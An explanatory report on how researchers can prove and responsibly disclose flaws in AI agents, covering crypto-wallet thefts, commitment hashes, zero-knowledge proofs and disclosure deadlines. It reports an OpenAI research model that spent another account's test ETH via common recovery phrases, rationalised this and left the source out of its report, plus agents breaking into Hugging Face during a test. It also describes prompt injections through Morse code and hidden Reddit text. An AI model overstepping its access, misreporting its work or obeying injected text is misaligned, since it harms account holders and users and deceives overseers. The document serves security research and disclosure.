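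The rule fits AI agents less well. A researcher who runs an open-source agent can connect its wallet to a fork, so that the agent handles its payments as if they were real. A researcher can't do this with a hosted agent, such as a trading bot on X, because its operator chooses which networks it connects to. The practical options are a test account from the operator or written permission to use a small sum on the public chain. x402warden's test is somewhere between these cases, because it used a public testnet but moved only the researcher's own coins and did not attack anyone's deployed contract. Individual programmes can set different rules, so the researcher should ask before sending any transactions.

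Test coins also belong to someone. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) covers an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 15 October. On 26 June, an internal research model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. It had to place smart contracts on Sepolia but had no funded wallet to pay the fees. It wrote a script that generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough test ETH. A recovery phrase produces a wallet's private keys, so the model could sign the payment itself.

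Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning about whether using publicly known keys was ethical. The model decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and Sepolia ether was "valueless". OpenAI rejected that reasoning because the account holder had given no permission. The test coins were evidently worth something to a developer who needed them quickly, because the model had already tried and failed to get some for free, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

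On a block explorer, this payment would look proper because the signature was valid and the fees went to the right place. The evidence of wrongdoing is all in OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI found the incident only on 25 September, after it had expanded its monitoring. The model's final report to its user did not say where the money came from. OpenAI redacted the amount, the address and the recovery phrase, so outsiders can't match its account to a particular public transaction. The admission is credible mainly because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing it.

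The model in this incident spent someone else's coins partly because it knew they were test coins, so vendors can also fairly ask whether an agent that fails on a testnet would act the same way with real ether. If the rules permit it, a researcher can answer by repeating the attack on the mainnet with a tiny sum of their own, as Patlan and colleagues did. Otherwise, the researcher can use a local fork that the agent can't easily tell from the live chain.

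### Records of real losses

A theft on the mainnet shows that the harm was real, but its cause can be just as uncertain as on a testnet. In March 2025, aixbt, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X, lost about 55 ETH. Its team said that an intruder had got into the dashboard used to control the agent, and denied that anyone had tricked the agent itself. The transfer is consistent with either explanation. The dashboard's login records could help decide between them, but they are held by the team rather than recorded on the blockchain.

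If the team is right, the theft was an ordinary break-in and is little evidence of whether language models can resist malicious text. PointGuard AI's *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* attributes a loss of the same size to memory poisoning in ElizaOS. That page may have combined two separate events, since the transfers Patlan and colleagues describe were of 0.001 ETH. A transaction hash would have let readers check which wallet lost the money.

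The evidence is much better for a theft in May 2026, because most of the attack happened in public. The Bankr service trades cryptocurrency when people send plain-language instructions to its bot, Bankrbot. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Rivera Campos (2026) explains in *How Grok got prompt-injected* that xAI held no administrative keys to this wallet. Anyone who could influence what Grok posted could in effect spend from it.

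The attacker asked Grok on X to translate a message in Morse code. Grok replied publicly with the translation, which instructed Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB, a little-known token, to a particular address. Bankrbot sent the tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that on 4 May Bankrbot posted that it had sent 3 billion DRB on Base and gave the recipient's address. Anyone could compare the post with the transaction on the blockchain.

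The posts and the transaction show the same token, amount and recipient, which makes other explanations, such as a stolen key, much less likely. Bankr's own account supports this. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, Bankr had once blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but had not carried the block over to the newest version of the agent, and added a new one after the theft. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, had earlier quoted Bankr's developer as saying that the bot no longer responded to Grok, which was "not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet".

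Grok's wallet held a membership token that unlocked larger transfers on Bankr, and reports still disagree about how it got there. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says that the attacker sent the token, while The Insider says that the attacker found it already there. Blockchain records can settle this, because the token's arrival is a transaction with a sender and a time. If the attacker did send it, an outsider was able to raise the agent's permissions without asking anyone, which would be a separate flaw.

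Blockchain records can't show who was at fault. Rivera Campos, who writes for a company that sells security tests for AI agents, describes the Morse code as a way past Grok's safety filters. But Grok arguably did nothing worse than translate a message when asked. Bankr's software treated a chatbot's public reply as an authorised payment order, a danger Bankr had recognised before. On the public evidence, Bankr seems to have made the larger mistake.

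The number of tokens lost is exact, but their dollar value is less certain because it depends on when they are priced, and a large sale lowers the price. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry with text labelled "AI generated", gives $150,000 to $200,000 in one place and roughly $155,000 to $180,000 in another. According to Bankr's developer, about 80% of the funds were later returned.

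People can delete public posts, unlike blockchain transactions. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the attacker deleted the X account after selling the tokens. Anyone who wants to use posts as evidence should save dated copies immediately, preferably through an independent archive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* attaches "reportedly" or "allegedly" to almost every step. That caution is sensible for the conversation but excessive for the transfer on Base, which anyone can check.

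Two weeks after the Grok theft, Bankr suffered another theft, this time without such a public trail. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, suggested the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. One victim, Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this to suggest that private keys had been stolen.

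Yu traced $440,000 to three addresses linked to the attacker, which made it fairly clear where the money went but not how the attacker took it. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malicious software. That advice would fit a key theft, but a cautious company might also give it before knowing the cause. Bankrbot's logs should contain an instruction for each transfer if the attacker used the bot, but may contain none if the attacker had the keys. Bankr could check this, but outsiders with only a block explorer could not.

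### What each record establishes

The table applies to genuine records that the reader has checked at their source, for example by looking up the hash instead of relying on a screenshot.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testnet transaction | Someone or something with the key sent test coins to that address at about that time | Whether an agent chose to send them, what it had read, and whether it would do the same with real money |
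| Mainnet transaction | The same, with real money | The cause, the owner's permission and how often the attack works |
| Wallet history on a block explorer | The order of payments, including earlier ones that may have prepared the attack | Who controls each address, and what the agent read or remembered between payments |
| Run on a local fork | Certain transactions have a certain effect on a contract's code and data at a chosen block | What a model would choose to do, how the tester or agent found the attack, and whether anyone had the sender's key |
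| Public posts that match a transaction | What someone asked the agent to do and what it announced, which can make one cause far more likely than the others | Hidden instructions, stored memory and the agent's permissions |
| Agent transcript that includes the hash | Which tool call produced the payment, if the operator's own logs agree | Whether ordinary customers use the same settings |
| Operator's incident report without the hash | What the operator admits | Whether the account matches any particular transaction |

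## How can a flaw be proved without publishing the exploit?

The evidence outsiders need to check a flaw usually includes the attack itself. If the researcher publishes it and the flaw is real, attackers can use it before customers have a fix. If only the vendor sees it, everyone else has to trust the researcher or the vendor. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues point out in *Cheesecloth* (2023) that a vendor can then ignore or postpone the problem while its users know nothing about it.

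The two sides often distrust each other as well. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues note in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023) that a bounty programme may suspect a researcher of exaggerating, while the researcher may fear that the programme will lower the reward once it has the exploit.

### Showing the attack to the vendor

The simplest method is to send the vendor a complete report and publish nothing. This protects users well and gives the vendor what it needs to test the attack, but it proves nothing to anyone else. If the vendor replies that the attack doesn't work, the public has two conflicting statements and no way to tell which is correct.

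A live session helps when the vendor and researcher suspect their setups differ. The vendor provides a test account on its own system, plants a new canary string and watches its logs while the researcher carries out the attack. If the attack reveals the string, the vendor can't blame the researcher's settings or a staged video. Both sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, as in any test of an unreliable attack.

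The vendor can still see the attack during the session, because the text passes through its servers. The researcher has to trust the vendor not to fix the flaw quietly and then deny it existed. A short record signed by both sides would reduce that risk and give outsiders evidence they can rely on. It could state the date, product version and number of successful runs without including the attack's wording.

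### Asking a third party to repeat it

A third party can repeat the attack under an embargo, a promise to keep the details secret until an agreed date. Outsiders then have to trust the tester instead of the researcher or the vendor, so the tester should be named and have a reputation to lose. SquareX said three researchers had repeated its Comet attack, but it did not name them.

An independent tester uses its own account and installs the software from the official source, so that nothing in the researcher's setup can affect the result. Most importantly, the tester is free to report a failure. If a researcher asks ten people to try an attack and names only the three who succeeded, readers will think the attack is far more reliable than it is. The researcher and the tester should therefore agree before any test that the tester will publish the result either way. The researcher can also let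 the vendor or a coordinating body choose the tester.

Anthropic uses outside testers on a large scale to check flaws that its models find in other people's open-source software. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that six security firms it had engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The firms rejected the other 367, so they were evidently able to report failures. But Anthropic chose the firms, and the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sensibly treats the number of patches as more reliable evidence, though it rises slowly. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers. Most of the 5,087 (3,225) had gone to maintainers directly, without the outside check.

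### Publishing a hash of the report

A researcher can also prove that a report existed by a certain date without showing it to anyone. The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the file or find a second file with the same code. The steps are:

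1. The researcher finishes the report, m, and generates a random value, r, of at least 128 bits.
2. The researcher joins the two, computes h = H(r ‖ m) with a public hash function H such as SHA-3, and publishes only h.
3. After the vendor fixes the flaw, the researcher publishes r and m.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If the result equals h, the report hasn't changed since the researcher published h.

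The random value r prevents guessing. Suppose an attacker suspects that a short report names one of 1,000 plugins and one of 1,000 functions in a standard sentence. Without r, the attacker could hash all million versions in about a second and find the match. Adding r means the attacker would have to try each version with about 3 × 10^38 random values.

Anthropic used such commitments in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found many unpatched flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published SHA-3 hashes of documents describing some of those flaws and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after Anthropic had reported the flaw. They noted that a hash proves nothing about what the files contain and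 that "they could be empty".

A hash can't show whether an attack works, because a description of an imaginary flaw can be hashed just as easily as a description of a real one. A researcher could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the descriptions that proved correct. Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November, addresses this second problem. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and it marks the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can count such withdrawals but can't learn what was wrong.

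Each hash in the ledger covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic lists no separate random value among the fields, but that probably matters little, because anyone trying to guess the contents would have to get long passages of text exactly right.

The date is weaker evidence because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm evidence needs an independent copy of the page. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the hash in a record they don't control. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft and not an adopted internet standard, describes how to do this with a public blockchain. If a block contains the hash, the file must have existed before that block was created.

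Even a firmly dated hash doesn't prove that its owner found the flaw first. The security company VulnCheck noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger where a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves, or another researcher may have told them.

In a dispute with a vendor, a hash mainly helps a researcher rebut the accusation that they rewrote the report afterwards. If SquareX had published a hash of its report to Perplexity on 4 November 2025, it could later have proved what the report contained on that date, but not that Perplexity had managed to open the document.

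### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an exploit works while keeping it secret. One party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For software, the statement is that the prover ran a certain program on a certain input and got a certain output (*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, 2026). In a sound proof system, a prover can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

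To prove an exploit, the prover makes the program public and keeps the input secret. Green and colleagues start with a compiled program and a mathematical model of the processor that runs it. They prove that a secret input, after a stated number of processor steps, puts the machine into a state that should be impossible. For example, the program might jump to an address that the verifier chose, or switch on a microphone it isn't allowed to use. The verifier learns how many steps the attack took, but not the input.

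They tested this on hacking exercises for the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices. Their system handled 216 instructions per second and produced 119 KB of proof for each one, so proving an attack of 50,000 instructions would take about four minutes and produce about 6 GB of proof. To address both sides' worries about being cheated, they suggest that a bounty programme could check the proof, agree on a reward and place the money in escrow until the researcher hands over the exploit.

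Cuéllar and colleagues proved three flaws in larger programs written in C. All three were already public and fixed, including Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that let strangers read a server's memory. They used a machine with 128 processor cores:

| Program | Steps to trigger the flaw | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
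| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

In this system the prover and verifier exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces only the verifier who took part, and anyone else has to trust that verifier. The proofs of Green and colleagues don't need this exchange, so a researcher can post one publicly and anyone can check it.

Smart contracts suit this kind of proof better because their code is public and runs the same way every time. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs in which the blockchain's state before and after an attack is public but the transactions are hidden. A researcher could use one to show that a contract can be drained. Neither such a proof nor a run on a local fork would show whether an AI agent would choose to send those transactions.

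### When a valid proof misleads

Green and colleagues warn that a zero-knowledge proof can pass every check and still mean nothing if the statement it proves is badly chosen. A case in 2026 showed that even experts can easily make this mistake.

That March, Google and several partners announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources. Google Research explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a zero-knowledge proof let others verify its estimates without seeing the attack. The secret was a quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. A public program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it needed, and the proof showed that this program had run and accepted the circuit.

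Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited bugs in the public checking program to forge a proof of a circuit that needed even fewer resources, but that no quantum computer could run. Google's original verification software accepted the forged proof. Google has since fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says the company's scientific claims are unaffected. The cryptography worked correctly, but it could only certify what the checking program did. Anyone who relies on such a proof also has to trust that someone has reviewed the checking program carefully.

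Secrecy didn't last long either. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a French researcher matched the hidden circuits about two months later, after reading the team's earlier papers. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly", because announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem and knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find.

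That advice carries over only partly to flaws in AI agents. A vendor can often fix an agent within weeks, so the secret doesn't have to last for years. But Gidney's point about attention may apply even more strongly, because many people can try prompt injections at home. If there were a public proof that a certain assistant leaks email, they would know where to look. Showing the proof only to the vendor or a bounty platform would be safer, at least at first.

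### Why hosted agents are harder

These methods need a program that both sides can inspect, but a hosted language model is usually private. The researcher doesn't have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so can't compute the proof. The vendor could, but a vendor that disputes the flaw has little reason to pay for the computation.

The computation is also very large. A model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly two billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. That is about 1,500 times the number of steps in the OpenSSL proof, so proving one token at the same speed would take more than six years. Proof systems designed for neural networks are much faster, but an attack on an agent may involve thousands of tokens and a far larger model.

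When an agent's output is random, what a proof shows depends on who chooses the random numbers. Green and colleagues discuss the same problem with programs that use random numbers as a defence. A successful proof suggests that the attack works reasonably often if the verifier supplies the numbers, but shows only that it works for some choice if the prover can choose them in private. If an injection succeeds once in a million runs, a prover with enough computing power could search for that one run and produce a valid proof of it. For an AI agent, the verifier should therefore supply the random numbers for many runs and require the prover to account for all of them.

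Such a proof may still be possible for part of an agent. The flaw Novee found in Gemini CLI, for example, was in the software around the model. A proof could show that a certain version approves a command the operator has forbidden, without revealing the command. It would not show whether an attacker could get the model to issue that command.

### Signed responses and sealed logs

A vendor could make some disputes easier to settle by digitally signing its server's responses. The signature would cover the time, the model version, the output, any tool calls and a hash of the input. A researcher could then show a journalist that a response came from the vendor, and the vendor couldn't dismiss the transcript as edited.

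But if the researcher keeps the input hidden, outsiders can't tell whether a stranger's web page caused the action or the user asked for it, so someone they trust still has to read the input. The signature also doesn't show how many attempts failed.

Some processors can sign a statement that identifies the software they have loaded, which is called hardware attestation. A vendor could use this as evidence that a test ran with the same model, system prompt and filters as the product customers use. Outsiders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an auditor would have to confirm that the identified software is what customers get.

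Vendors can also seal their logs so that any later change can be detected. A draft published through the IETF (2026) describes how to do this for sensor readings. At regular intervals, the operator hashes a batch of records, links the result to the previous one and sends a hash to an outside timestamp service. If a customer disputes a shipment months later, the operator discloses only the relevant batches. An AI vendor could do the same with the log entries for a disputed attack, which would protect other customers' conversations.

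The draft's method seals records that another system has already produced, so it preserves any mistakes in them and can't show that they were accurate or complete. It is most useful if the vendor seals the logs before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

### Letting investigators inside

A company can instead let a few outsiders examine its private records and publish their conclusions. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026. The investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms of access in unusual detail.

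The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. By the third visit they had about 1,300, most of them found through a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and estimated from the results that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly about how the company had assembled the data.

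OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The report therefore opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but three named people saw it and judged that it didn't change the result.

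The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. They couldn't search its systems or run the main model involved, and they had agreed with the company on seven questions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but they had a real conflict of interest, and their disclosure helps readers judge it.

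OpenAI had already acknowledged the break-in, so these investigators didn't have to decide whether it had happened. Similar access could also help with a disputed flaw. An outside researcher may be able to show that the attack succeeded, but usually can't find out why the vendor's test failed. An investigator with access could make the comparisons that require the vendor's logs and filters, then publicly report the success rate and the cause of the disagreement without revealing the attack.

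Few vendors would arrange six days of access over a $500 bounty, but most disputes would need much less. One trusted person could probably compare a few dozen runs with the vendor's logs in a day.

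## When may a researcher publish a flaw the vendor disputes?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed period. It works best when both sides accept that the flaw exists. A vendor that denies the flaw won't produce a fix, so the researcher has to decide how long to wait and how much to reveal afterwards. Most disclosure guides eventually allow publication, but their waiting periods range from a few weeks to four months.

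### What the standards ask of vendors

Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of ISO/IEC 29147, covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories. The European edition of ISO/IEC 30111, published under the same general title, *Information technology* (2020), covers the investigation and repair between those steps. ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vendor's disclosure policy to give a preferred contact method but makes a disclosure timeline optional. ISO/IEC 30111 recommends publishing when a fix is available, which gives little guidance when the vendor believes there is nothing to fix.

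The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111 seems to have dropped failed reproduction as a ground for ending an investigation. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the older edition, includes "no repro" among the possible grounds. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle flaws, outlines the newer edition in its *ISO/IEC 30111:2019 Crosswalk*, which lists four grounds: the report is a duplicate, the product is obsolete, the bug has no security effect, or the flaw belongs to another vendor. If that outline is complete, a vendor can no longer cite the standard to justify closing a report only because it could not reproduce the flaw. ISO marked the 2019 edition, *Information technology*, for revision in September 2025, so the list may change again.

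### How long researchers wait

CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after they are reported to it, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an earlier or later date in special circumstances, such as active attacks. CERT/CC tells vendors when it plans to publish and will negotiate the date.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the patch so that users can install it first. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days, and the 90 days shrink to seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The policy page makes no exception for a vendor that denies the flaw.

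Other organisations have chosen similar periods. The Open Source Security Foundation's model *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 90-day maximum and gives a project 21 days to send its first reply. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days with no extensions, but this period may lapse if the vendor says it won't fix the flaw or issue an advisory.

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the most direct advice about uncooperative vendors. If a vendor has reviewed a report and decided to take no action, the researcher is no longer obliged to coordinate with it and may publish or ask a coordinator, a neutral organisation such as CERT/CC, to step in.

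It takes longer to establish that a vendor has stopped responding. If the two sides have been in contact, CERT/CC considers the vendor unresponsive once it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed. If they never agreed on a date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. A researcher who can't reach the vendor at all may publish or go to a coordinator, and CERT/CC gives no minimum wait for that case. SquareX waited 15 days after sending a report that Perplexity says it couldn't open, which would still have been shorter than any of the usual deadlines.

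### What each side owes the other

The vendor's first duty is to have a working channel for reports. An email address or web form is enough if someone reads the submissions and can open them. The researcher should use that channel and send the report in an ordinary format, since a link that needs permission to open can delay both sides by weeks.

Next, the vendor should acknowledge the report. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), an edition that ISO has since replaced, recommended doing so within seven calendar days. That target is still reasonable because an acknowledgement takes a minute and doesn't commit the vendor to anything.

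If the attack then fails in the vendor's test, the vendor has to explain what it did. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises a prompt, courteous message that is specific about what the vendor tried, and suggests putting the report on hold in the meantime. A message such as "We ran your file ten times on version 2.3 from a new account, and the agent never called the mail tool" helps the researcher work out why the attack failed, whereas "We were unable to reproduce this" does not. The vendor can also ask for a specific missing item, such as an export of the agent's memory.

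CERT/CC considers it reasonable for a vendor to reject a report if the researcher gets a summary of the analysis and a chance to appeal. It also tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to reject it, since some wasted work is better than dismissing a real flaw. That advice suits a coordinator better than a company that receives mostly machine-written reports, but even a busy company can describe its test in two sentences.

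When the vendor asks questions, the researcher should send the missing item within about a week, repeat the attack on the current version and say so if the attack no longer works. Replying only with the publication date does not help the vendor find the flaw.

The researcher should warn the vendor before publishing. CERT/CC recommends sending an unresponsive vendor a courtesy copy a few days ahead. A longer warning makes sense if the vendor disputes the flaw, because it may want to test again after reading the full account.

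Finally, the researcher should publish the vendor's answer verbatim next to the claim, much as a CVE record can note that the vendor disputes the vulnerability. The answer should include any test results the vendor is willing to share. If the vendor sends nothing, the researcher can say so and give the dates of the unanswered messages. This takes the researcher very little effort and lets readers judge the disagreement for themselves.

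### A failed test on day 20

Suppose a researcher reports that an AI office assistant leaks files after reading an email containing malicious instructions, and proposes to publish in 90 days. The vendor acknowledges the report on day 5. On day 20 it writes that it tried ten times to reproduce the leak and failed, describes its test account and asks for the researcher's request identifiers.

This message doesn't end the vendor's review, so the researcher isn't yet free to publish. On day 24 the researcher sends the identifiers and reports that the attack worked in six of ten runs in a new test. The difference between this result and the vendor's suggests that their setups differ. On day 33 the vendor finds from its logs that the researcher's account has a feature the test account lacks. It turns the feature on, sees the leak and starts work on a fix.

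If the vendor instead fails again to reproduce the attack on day 33, the two sides could hold a live session or ask a third party to test it under an embargo. If the results still conflict, the researcher sends the vendor a draft around day 80, asks for a statement and publishes on day 90 with both sets of results.

Or the vendor might say nothing more after day 20, despite several reminders. Each policy then leads to a different date:

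| Policy | Earliest publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's advice to researchers, if no date was agreed | Day 62, plus a few days' notice | Six weeks after the vendor's last reply |
| CERT/CC's own deadline, if the researcher reports to it on day 27 | About day 72 | 45 days after that report |
| Project Zero | Day 90 | No patch |
| OpenSSF | Day 90 | The project replied within 21 days |
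| VulnCheck | Day 120 | No patch, and no statement that the vendor won't fix the flaw |

The researcher in this example proposed day 90 at the start, so keeping to that date is fairer than switching to the shortest period in the table.

If the vendor had closed the report for good on day 20, CERT/CC's advice would let the researcher publish on day 21. Publishing then would be hasty if the vendor's message shows that it tested the wrong version. A reply pointing out the mistake would delay publication by a week or two and might get the flaw fixed.

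A vendor's failure to reproduce the flaw shouldn't restart the 90-day disclosure period. Otherwise, the vendor could gain another 90 days by running one careless test on day 89. But if the researcher causes a delay, for instance by not sending an essential file until day 60, they should give the vendor extra time.

### Publishing the exploit itself

A researcher can disclose that a flaw exists without publishing a working attack. The case for including the attack is stronger when the vendor denies the flaw, because other people can run it to find out who is right. Users also have more reason to act on a warning they can check. A vendor that says the attack doesn't work has little basis for objecting that publishing it endangers customers.

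That last argument works against the vendor but not against its customers, who had no part in the vendor's decision and will lose data if the vendor is wrong. The results that strangers post may also be misleading, since people are more likely to share a success than a failure.

Whether publishing a flaw protects users depends on how many of them can act on it. Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and attackers who already know the flaw would reach 1% of them, or 100 people. Publishing a working exploit raises the rate to 5% among those who keep using the risky feature. If 60% of users switch it off, attackers reach 200 of the remaining 4,000. If 90% switch it off, attackers reach 50 of the remaining 1,000. With these invented figures, publication reduces harm only if more than 80% of users switch the feature off, which is a high response rate to expect from a blog post.

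A warning without the exploit might do better. If it raised the attack rate only to 1.5% and 60% of users still responded, attackers would reach 60 people. CERT/CC has long followed a similar approach. When it adopted its 45-day deadline in October 2000, it said it would still not publish exploit code, according to Government Technology. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes the aim as helping defenders act without giving attackers a greater advantage.

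Researchers have several choices between silence and full publication. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but includes no technical details or exploit code (Willis, 2025). It is mainly meant to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. In a dispute, such a notice would also put the date of the report on public record, but it would not give outsiders enough information to test the claim.

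The researcher can go further and publish partial details, such as the affected feature, the preconditions, the attack's success rate and the setting that stops it. A transcript with the attacker's text removed can still show the agent reading an email and then sending a file to a stranger. Users learn what to switch off, and other specialists can judge whether the account is plausible.

A third option is to describe the flaw now and release the exploit code a month later, or to give the code immediately to only a few named testers. This works well when turning a description into an exploit takes weeks of skilled work. It delays attackers much less for prompt injection, which many people can try at home, so the researcher may also have to withhold both the injected text and where it is placed.

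When a vendor disputes a flaw in an agent, it is usually best to publish partial details first, along with a way to avoid the attack. Publishing the full exploit is easier to justify later, if the vendor still denies the flaw after independent testers have confirmed it and users have had time to protect themselves.

### Rehberger's month of agent flaws

In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on AI tools, under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first 15. They covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the coding agents Jules, from Google, and Devin. Three of the 15 reports were about Devin.

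Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, and those in Copilot and the code editor Cursor had CVE numbers. But in what Willison called "an alarming number of cases", the vendor had not fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days. Rehberger published anyway, explaining in several of the posts that users should be able to protect themselves and "make informed risk decisions".

Willison thought that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would make the tools much less useful, and he described some of the products as insecure by design. If he is right, many of these vendors could have reproduced the attack and decided not to fix the flaw. Waiting longer to publish would then have achieved very little, since neither more time nor better evidence would have produced a fix.

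Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves even if the flaw remains. A company that learns that Devin can leak secrets through its browser and command shell can keep valuable passwords out of Devin's reach. But publication also helps attackers, because they can copy the published attacks. Those on the coding agent OpenHands were short enough for Willison to quote in one-sentence summaries.

Secrecy may not have protected users for long. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported one of the flaws, which was in an Anthropic tool that gives models access to files. If two people acting in good faith find the same flaw, an attacker may find it too. CERT/CC advises a vendor that gets a second, independent report to consider fixing and publishing the flaw sooner.

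### When the vendor says the flaw is fixed

A vendor can also say an attack no longer works when the researcher says it still does. This happened in 2025 between Perplexity and Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own browsing agent.

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes how hidden text in a Reddit comment could take control of Comet's assistant when a user asked it to summarise the page. The assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

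Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, but Brave's retest on 28 July showed the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice of publication. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August. Brave later added to the post that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped "the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported the problem again.

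Perplexity disagreed. Its head of communications said that the company had worked directly with Brave and that "this vulnerability is fixed," according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

Both statements could be accurate. Perplexity may have blocked the exact attack that Brave reported, while Brave meant attacks of the same kind. Brave didn't publish the details of its last test or a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remained. Brave also competes with Perplexity, which is another reason to want those details. But Perplexity had already accepted the original flaw, and Brave's post included a test result in Perplexity's favour, which makes Brave's later correction more believable.

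The case shows why a researcher should retest a fix as carefully as a vendor tests a report, since a partial fix can pass a few retests. Brave published the details only a week after its retest appeared to confirm the fix, while the product was still partly vulnerable. Under Project Zero's rule, it would have waited 30 days after the fix, until about 12 September. Users of a hosted service don't need that time to install an update, but the researcher could use it to try variations of the attack.

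PPC Land reports that Brave found in October that it could also inject instructions through screenshots, and that Perplexity's security team wrote that month that prompt injection was still unsolved. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the same risk across the industry, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

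### Where AI agents don't fit the usual rules

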